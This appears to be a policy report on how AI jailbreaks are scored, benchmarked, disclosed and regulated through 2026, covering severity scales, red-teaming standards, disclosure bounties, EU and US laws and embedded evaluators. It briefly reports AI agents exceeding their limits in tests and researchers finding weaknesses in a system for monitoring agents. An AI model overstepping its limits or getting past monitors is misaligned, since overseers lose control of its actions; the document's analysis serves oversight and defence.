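The most important change is the Forum's ceiling, which should prevent a jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly from getting a high rating. In Anthropic's draft, such a jailbreak could still get a high total if it was public, broad and easy to use, because any capability gain above zero lets the other three scores count in full. The Forum's floor should keep a jailbreak that unlocks very dangerous abilities from getting a low rating just because it is hard to find.

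Taken literally, the Forum's definition of the top capability score might give a complete jailbreak of a mediocre model the same three points as a complete jailbreak of the best model. To avoid this, assessors would have to apply the comparison with existing tools strictly.

Version 1.0 is still a trial. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. Kumari, in *Explained* (2026), writes that the Forum will test it against different jailbreaks. Like Anthropic's draft, the framework covers only cybersecurity, so companies still lack a shared scale for jailbreaks that get models to help with biological weapons.

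Both scales resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) warns that such scores ignore where people use the software. The same jailbreak matters far more in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. US federal agencies used CVSS scores for years to decide which flaws to fix first, until their cybersecurity agency replaced that rule with one that also accounts for circumstances such as whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. The article also favors having an independent body own the scale, because AI companies have an interest in rating jailbreaks of their own models as minor. Its writer, a security practitioner, helped found one candidate, a scoring project at OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance.

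Neither scale gives extra points to a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* does. 0DIN, a programme that pays for reports of flaws in AI systems, calculates

score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*S* + 0.3*Q*),

where *V* is the share of tested vendors affected, *M* the share of models, *S* the share of subjects to which the technique can be adapted, and *Q* the average quality of the answers. If everything else is equal, a jailbreak that works on all of five vendors scores two points more than one that works on a single vendor. That would be useful to an attacker whose first provider bans them, and it also tells the Forum which jailbreaks to pass on first.

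A common scale helps companies understand each other's warnings, but it does not make their safeguards equally strong. Two companies can agree that a jailbreak is critical, yet one may repair it in a day and the other in three months. The moving baseline could even help excuse weak safeguards, because a jailbreak of a well-guarded model provides no capability gain and scores zero if a competitor's poorly guarded model already gives the same help. The Forum stresses that companies should still handle such flaws under their ordinary policies.

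### FAR.AI's minimum standard

Severity scales apply to jailbreaks that someone has already found. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a proposed requirement for models. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered version of a listed set of jailbreaks should reliably get a model to give practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

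They started with readily available attacks because defining how much protection is enough is much harder. It would require estimating who the attackers are, what they could do with the answers and how much harm would follow. It is easier to agree that a leading model should withstand publicly known techniques that other companies already block. Automated attacks also help the developer fix weaknesses, since the software that finds a weakness can generate thousands of examples for training a classifier. FAR.AI acknowledges that passing does not make a model secure. Failing is more informative because it means that better engineering could have prevented the jailbreak.

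Companies could train their models to pass the test. The standard's 67 techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, too many for a company to memorise, but a classifier trained on those techniques might pass and still miss a new one. FAR.AI encourages developers to use its method to generate training data. This is reasonable for a minimum standard, because the known attacks stop working whatever the company's motive, but it makes the result a poorer guide to how the model would resist other attacks. To limit this problem, testers could hold back some techniques and replace them regularly. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard over time, and has left attacks that adapt to a model's answers for later versions.

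Companies may also disagree about what counts as "reasonable" safeguards or "reliably" getting help. A jailbreak that worked on 70% of requests would fall short of the leaderboard's 75% threshold but would still satisfy many attackers.

This measure could do more to bring weak safeguards up to a common level than any other that developers and testers have proposed so far, because it gives a specific target to the companies that fail. FAR.AI cannot make those companies meet the target, and it would have to retest every release because earlier fixes have not always lasted.

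### Benchmarks with and without names

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, takes a different approach. Its jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, grades a model's answers to harmful prompts under normal conditions, then grades them by the same rules under attack. The "Resilience Gap" is the difference:

gap = normal safety score − score under attack.

All 39 models tested did worse under attack than they did normally. The gap between the two results shows how much protection a jailbreak removes, but a small gap does not mean that a model is safe. A hypothetical model that falls from 60 to 55 has a smaller gap than one that falls from 95 to 75, but it is still weaker under attack.

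MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports its results without naming the models tested. Anonymity may make companies more willing to take part, but customers cannot use the results to choose a provider, and a company with a bad score faces no public pressure to improve.

Version 0.7 sets out a method for building future benchmarks and contains no new scores. MLCommons found that testers often used informal collections of attacks, so two organisations could both claim to have tested jailbreaks after running quite different tests. The new method assigns each attack to exactly one category according to how it works. It also recommends checking automated graders separately for each category, because a grader with good average results can still perform poorly in one area, as FAR.AI's did in biology. The categories cover only single-message attacks, and Cisco found that some models resist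 those well but fail against attacks spread over several turns.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which followed on 1 December, names the models and lets anyone reuse the results. Gray Swan (2026) also tests models privately for developers, so it pays for the public tests itself and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, but this does not seem to have skewed the results in its favour. One of its open models did worst on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time, iAfrica reported. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hopes that publicity will start a "race to the top". For now, the tracker makes differences easier to see, but companies can choose whether to act on them.

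### Who accepts reports from outside

Researchers who find a jailbreak often have nowhere to report it. In August, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave reviewed the main developers' arrangements for receiving such reports (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026). Both have a stake in better treatment of outside testers, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI.

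| Developer | How outsiders could report a jailbreak in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty for accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, cyber | Unpaid programme for Fable 5, open to anyone, with no such agreement |
| OpenAI, weapons | Bounty for accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback tools inside its products. Its flaw-reporting programme excludes jailbreaks |
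| xAI, now SpaceXAI | An email address. Its bounty programme excludes problems with models |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its flaw-reporting programme |

Google argues that a programme designed for software flaws is the wrong place for jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. But Google's feedback tools give researchers no way to describe the technique and no assurance that anyone will act. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including answers about building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

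The paper's main criticism of the bounties is their secrecy. Anthropic's weapons-related bounty programme forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after they have been fixed, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A researcher whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may therefore be unable to warn that competitor. The companies also grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, even though admitting to a serious jailbreak would hurt their reputations. Researchers who test a company's model without joining its programme risk breaking its terms of use.

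Companies have a good reason for some secrecy. A software maker can usually publish the details of a flaw once customers have installed the fix, but a jailbreak may keep working on other companies' models, and nobody can fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep harmful answers and full prompts secret. They want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to tell governments and other affected developers sooner.

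A common disclosure rule based on their proposals would keep reporting open all year and cover both weapons and cyber jailbreaks. Each company would publish its grading rules, and an independent expert would hear appeals. To help researchers outside a bounty programme, the rule would also have to protect good-faith testing from legal threats and set a deadline for a reply. Anthropic's cyber programme already has several of these features. Anyone can report a jailbreak through it, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies.

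Fear of lawsuits could discourage companies from adopting such a rule, because a written report of a danger can later help a plaintiff prove negligence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) cautions that companies might share less if sharing a warning automatically created a duty to report an incident to a regulator. The Forum recommends keeping information sharing separate from incident reporting.

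Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose eventually handing the work to an independent clearinghouse. It would grade each report, notify every affected developer at the same time, and give them the same limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though developers can choose whether to respond.

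A clearinghouse could reach xAI and Mistral as easily as the Forum's members, so it would be more useful than the present exchange for getting the same weakness fixed at every provider. It could also publish how long each company took to fix the same jailbreak, which no current benchmark measures.

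## 2025 to December 2026: laws, government tests and voluntary accords

Governments can make safeguards compulsory, whereas developers can ignore a severity rating, a leaderboard or a competitor's warning. Most of the rules governments have adopted so far require companies to describe their safeguards rather than reach a fixed level of protection. The table compares the main instruments as they stood in early December 2026.

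| Instrument | What it requires | Who checks | Penalty | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and the safety chapter of its code | Risks that are "acceptable" by the company's own criteria | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, or removal from the market | Ordinary fraud, less advanced models, hosts of other firms' models |
| EU ban on sexualised deepfakes | Sufficient safeguards, with no measure yet | National authorities and the AI Office | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million | Websites abroad, countries without a regulator |
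| California's SB 53 | Publishing a safety framework and following it | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Smaller developers, ordinary fraud, abusive imagery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | The attorney general and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| UK and US government testing | Nothing | Government researchers | None | Developers that refuse access to unreleased models |
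| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | An auditor the company hires | None | Everyone except the six signatories |

### The European code

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers can show they meet these duties by following the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. CSET described the chapter as a minimum standard that might shape expectations worldwide.

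According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories will release a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Their safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Examples include filtering prompts and answers, and limiting API access to vetted users, but companies may choose other measures.

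This wording requires a level of protection, but each signatory sets that level through its own criteria for acceptable risk. The provisions on safeguards specify no maximum jailbreak success rate and no minimum number of hours that a classifier must withstand attack, so two companies could deploy classifiers of very different strength and both claim to comply.

The reporting duties are more demanding. By the time a signatory releases a model, it normally has to give the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that judgment. The report has to describe every safeguard and its limitations, compare the risk with and without safeguards, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Signatories usually have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months. The AI Office can therefore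 compare safeguards even though some developers publish almost nothing about theirs.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the part relevant to misuse. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The law still applies to providers that don't sign. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

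Signing is weak evidence that a provider has good safeguards. Mistral signed and still came last in the Future of Life Institute's summer index, though the institute graded the company before the Commission could punish anyone for breaking these rules.

Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers since 2 August 2026. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what providers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

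The AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set covered safety, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself.

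In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents and what they had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also wanted the EU to verify what providers declare about themselves. By then, the Commission had apparently only asked questions.

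The office has to justify any fine, so a cautious start is understandable, but it gives companies with weak safeguards little reason to hurry. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI warned in July that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The November questions were also mainly about AI agents that had exceeded their limits, not about customers misusing a model.

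### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the developer approaches "applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks".

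The law lets the state enforce promises that used to be voluntary, but it sets no minimum for what a company must promise. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under such a rule, xAI and Google DeepMind would have had to explain why they weakened the wording of their frameworks in 2025.

SB 53 covers the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This includes incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It includes cyberattacks only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, so the law may not cover a break-in in which a criminal directs the model.

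The European and Californian rules may reinforce each other. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed framework contents and marked which came from the EU code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. If a company publishes one framework for both, California's attorney general might be able to enforce a commitment the company wrote to meet the EU code.

New York came closer to setting a minimum. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's SB 53. The final law requires developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. The shorter deadline helps the state respond when a safeguard fails,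 but it does not require companies to have effective safeguards.

### Tests without a duty to fix

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its US counterpart, test unreleased models by agreement with the developers. They look for jailbreaks by hand and with software, often with help that ordinary attackers wouldn't have, such as the text of the developer's policy. Developers may also provide a model with weaker safeguards so that testers can measure what it can do. This carries risk, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models' activity had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two outside partners.

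The UK institute published guidance on evaluating misuse safeguards in February 2025. Under the guidance, a developer should state whom its safeguards must stop and from doing what, describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, and plan how to reassess them after release. It should then justify why all this is enough. The guidance makes companies' arguments easier to compare, but each developer still chooses its own target. Developers have begun to write guidance too, such as OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

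Neither government body can force a developer to fix the problems it finds. OpenAI chose to fix the vulnerabilities that the British testers found in ChatGPT Agent, but Anthropic released Fable 5 before the testers had finished examining it. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a scheme for the US government to examine frontier models before release, but this scheme is also voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

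Testers can examine an open-weight model without anyone's permission. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Such tests let governments at least warn buyers about foreign developers they cannot regulate.

Test results also have limits as a basis for legal requirements. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the settings of the test. A law that required a certain score would also have to specify those settings.

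### Evaluators inside the companies

In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's and the right to publish their main findings. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluators then argued about what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports. The companies have reason for concern, because an evaluator who sees how one developer trains its models may later work for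 another. But training details can be essential for judging a model's risk.

Anthropic gave METR fairly generous terms. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices and had access close to that of its own risk staff, though not to customer data, legal advice or, by default, model architecture. Anthropic can redact material in a few categories fixed in advance but cannot veto a report, and METR may say publicly if it finds the redactions excessive, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

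Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Faculty, was less reassuring. Anthropic pays Faculty directly for the work, and Faculty is part of the consulting firm Accenture, with which Anthropic already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against embedding firms that have other significant business with the company they assess.

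OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues, rightly it seems from the published terms, that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

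For misuse, what the evaluations cover matters more than the terms of access. OpenAI's first assessments concern how models behave during training and internal use. METR (2026) lists similar work for October and November. METR reviewed two sections of an Anthropic risk report, one on misaligned models and one on automated research. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

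These matters are serious, but they provide little evidence about whether a customer can get help with a weapon. Embedded evaluators could measure what jailbreak testers cannot see, such as how long an account stays open after a serious flag or how often a banned user returns. The assignments the companies have described do not appear to include such measurements.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a one-page accord. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the four layers each company promised: internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from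 getting into other systems in unintended ways.

The accord does not specify how strong a control has to be. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single test method. Two auditors could therefore approve safeguards of very different strength. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could narrow that difference, but companies with weaker safeguards would help write them.

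The government and the companies set their first deadlines on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Outsiders can use the deadlines to check whether each company has an auditor, but not whether the auditor has found anything.

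Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, although they host many of the models concerned. Mistral did not sign either, and no Chinese developer did. The accord could still matter later, because it includes a statement that governments may turn these measures into law.

### An order against one company

The export-control order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 was far harsher than any penalty under these laws so far, and it came without a hearing or a published test that Anthropic had failed. It set a precedent that the US government can withdraw a model over its safeguards without any law on AI safeguards. Any American developer now has reason to fear a similar order, but none can learn from this one how strong its classifiers need to be.

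There is little sign that the order changed other companies' safeguards. When FAR.AI tested Google's and xAI's APIs in the following weeks, neither blocked any plain requests about hacking. A month is a short time to build a classifier, though, and either company may have strengthened other safeguards. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra later that summer, but it gave the model's capabilities as the reason. The commitments Anthropic made to get Fable 5 back bind only Anthropic.

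### Grok's images and the European ban

In the other case, pressure on xAI led to a rule for everyone. The company's chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X, briefly let people create sexualised images of real people. One target was Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Several countries restricted access to X, and X announced new limits on Grok's image tool.

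European legislators then added to the AI Act a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers tools designed to undress people in photographs or to make child sexual abuse material, as well as services that don't protect sufficiently against such misuse, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). A missing safeguard against this misuse is therefore itself a violation, which makes the ban stricter than any other instrument in the table.

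A strict rule is easier to justify for non-consensual nudes than for biology or hacking. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to make a nude image from a stranger's photograph, so a filter can block nearly all such requests without hindering professional work. Providers do not yet know exactly how effective the filter must be. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission has published only draft guidelines and will take comments until 8 January 2027. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* reports a concern that victims may have to prove they are identifiable in an image before the ban protects them.

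Enforcement started slowly. UA.News, citing a German think tank, reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed a regulator, and eleven other countries had only temporary ones. The Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading. App stores and search engines may be more useful targets than the websites, because they have offices in Europe and much more to lose.

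Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects the ban at least to make large companies think harder about protective measures. Nobody seems to have run the same image requests on the models of xAI's competitors before and after January, so it is unknown whether the scandal had already changed their practices. Unlike the order against Anthropic, the scandal led to a change in the law for all of these companies within eleven months.

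### Buyers, hosts, courts and insurers

Large customers can set requirements that the law does not. A government could buy only models that meet a named standard, such as FAR.AI's, and require a new test for each version. This would affect any developer that wants the contract, wherever it is based, but not one that relies on individual subscriptions. Companies that buy models also have little reason to pay for strict misuse safeguards, because false positives block their own legitimate requests and most of the harm from misuse falls on other people.

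Cloud hosts could do more to safeguard open-weight models by refusing to serve them without a classifier and account monitoring, even if the developer is in another country and has never signed any accord. If only one host did this, customers who dislike the restrictions would move to another, so the main hosts would all have to adopt similar conditions. Customers who rent bare hardware and install the model themselves would still avoid the restrictions.

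Courts can make providers pay for weak safeguards after someone has been hurt. The 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting may establish whether an American provider has a duty to act on what its monitoring finds, and every competitor would notice a large judgment. In Europe, a directive adopted in 2024 gave member states until 9 December 2026 to extend strict product liability to software. The directive covers injury and property damage, and it does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party's act contributed to the harm. Victims still have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, and a person who loses money to a scam email will rarely know which model wrote it.

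Insurers could price that legal risk by charging lower premiums for models that withstand independent tests. They would need records of losses, which are starting to exist for hacking and fraud. There are no such records for an engineered pandemic, and the damage would exceed any policy, so a premium would not reflect the risk.

California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, would have had the state license private auditors to certify AI developers. In the original version, certification would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. That defence would give companies a reason to seek an audit, and licensing would give the state a way to punish careless auditors, which the White House accord lacks. But auditors might compete for clients by being lenient, and a victim could then lose a lawsuit because of a certificate that should never have been issued.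 The state would therefore need to set the test and check some of the audits itself.

### Small developers, old rules and foreign models

The European safety chapter lets smaller firms submit less detailed reports but still requires them to have robust safeguards. The experts who led its drafting answered the usual objection, that only large companies can afford binding rules, by saying they wrote it for only about 5 to 15 providers. SB 53, by contrast, exempts developers from its framework duties based on their revenue, however dangerous their models are. The European approach is better suited to preventing misuse, because attackers can do harm with a model whatever its provider's revenue.

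Rules can also go out of date quickly. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the strictest category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The drafters warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years, most of them far from the most advanced. They recommended reviewing the chapter about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. Even two years is slow, given that Anthropic greatly reduced the computing power needed to run its classifiers within one year. Instead of naming a technology, a law could require models to withstand a set of attacks that a public body updates each year, but that body would need skilled staff. The drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and advised it to copy the UK institute's higher pay and faster hiring.

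No law can add a classifier to a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded. The European chapter deals with this before release by requiring safeguards that suit the way a company distributes its model, such as withholding the parameters at first. Foreign developers have to comply if they offer a model in the EU, though it would be hard to collect a fine from a company with no European business.

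The chapter does not require developers to protect a model's parameters from theft if a more capable model is already free to download, since a thief would gain little, but its commitment on misuse safeguards has no such exemption. A provider whose model has become less capable than a freely downloadable one would still have to argue to the AI Office that the remaining risk was acceptable before switching off its classifiers.
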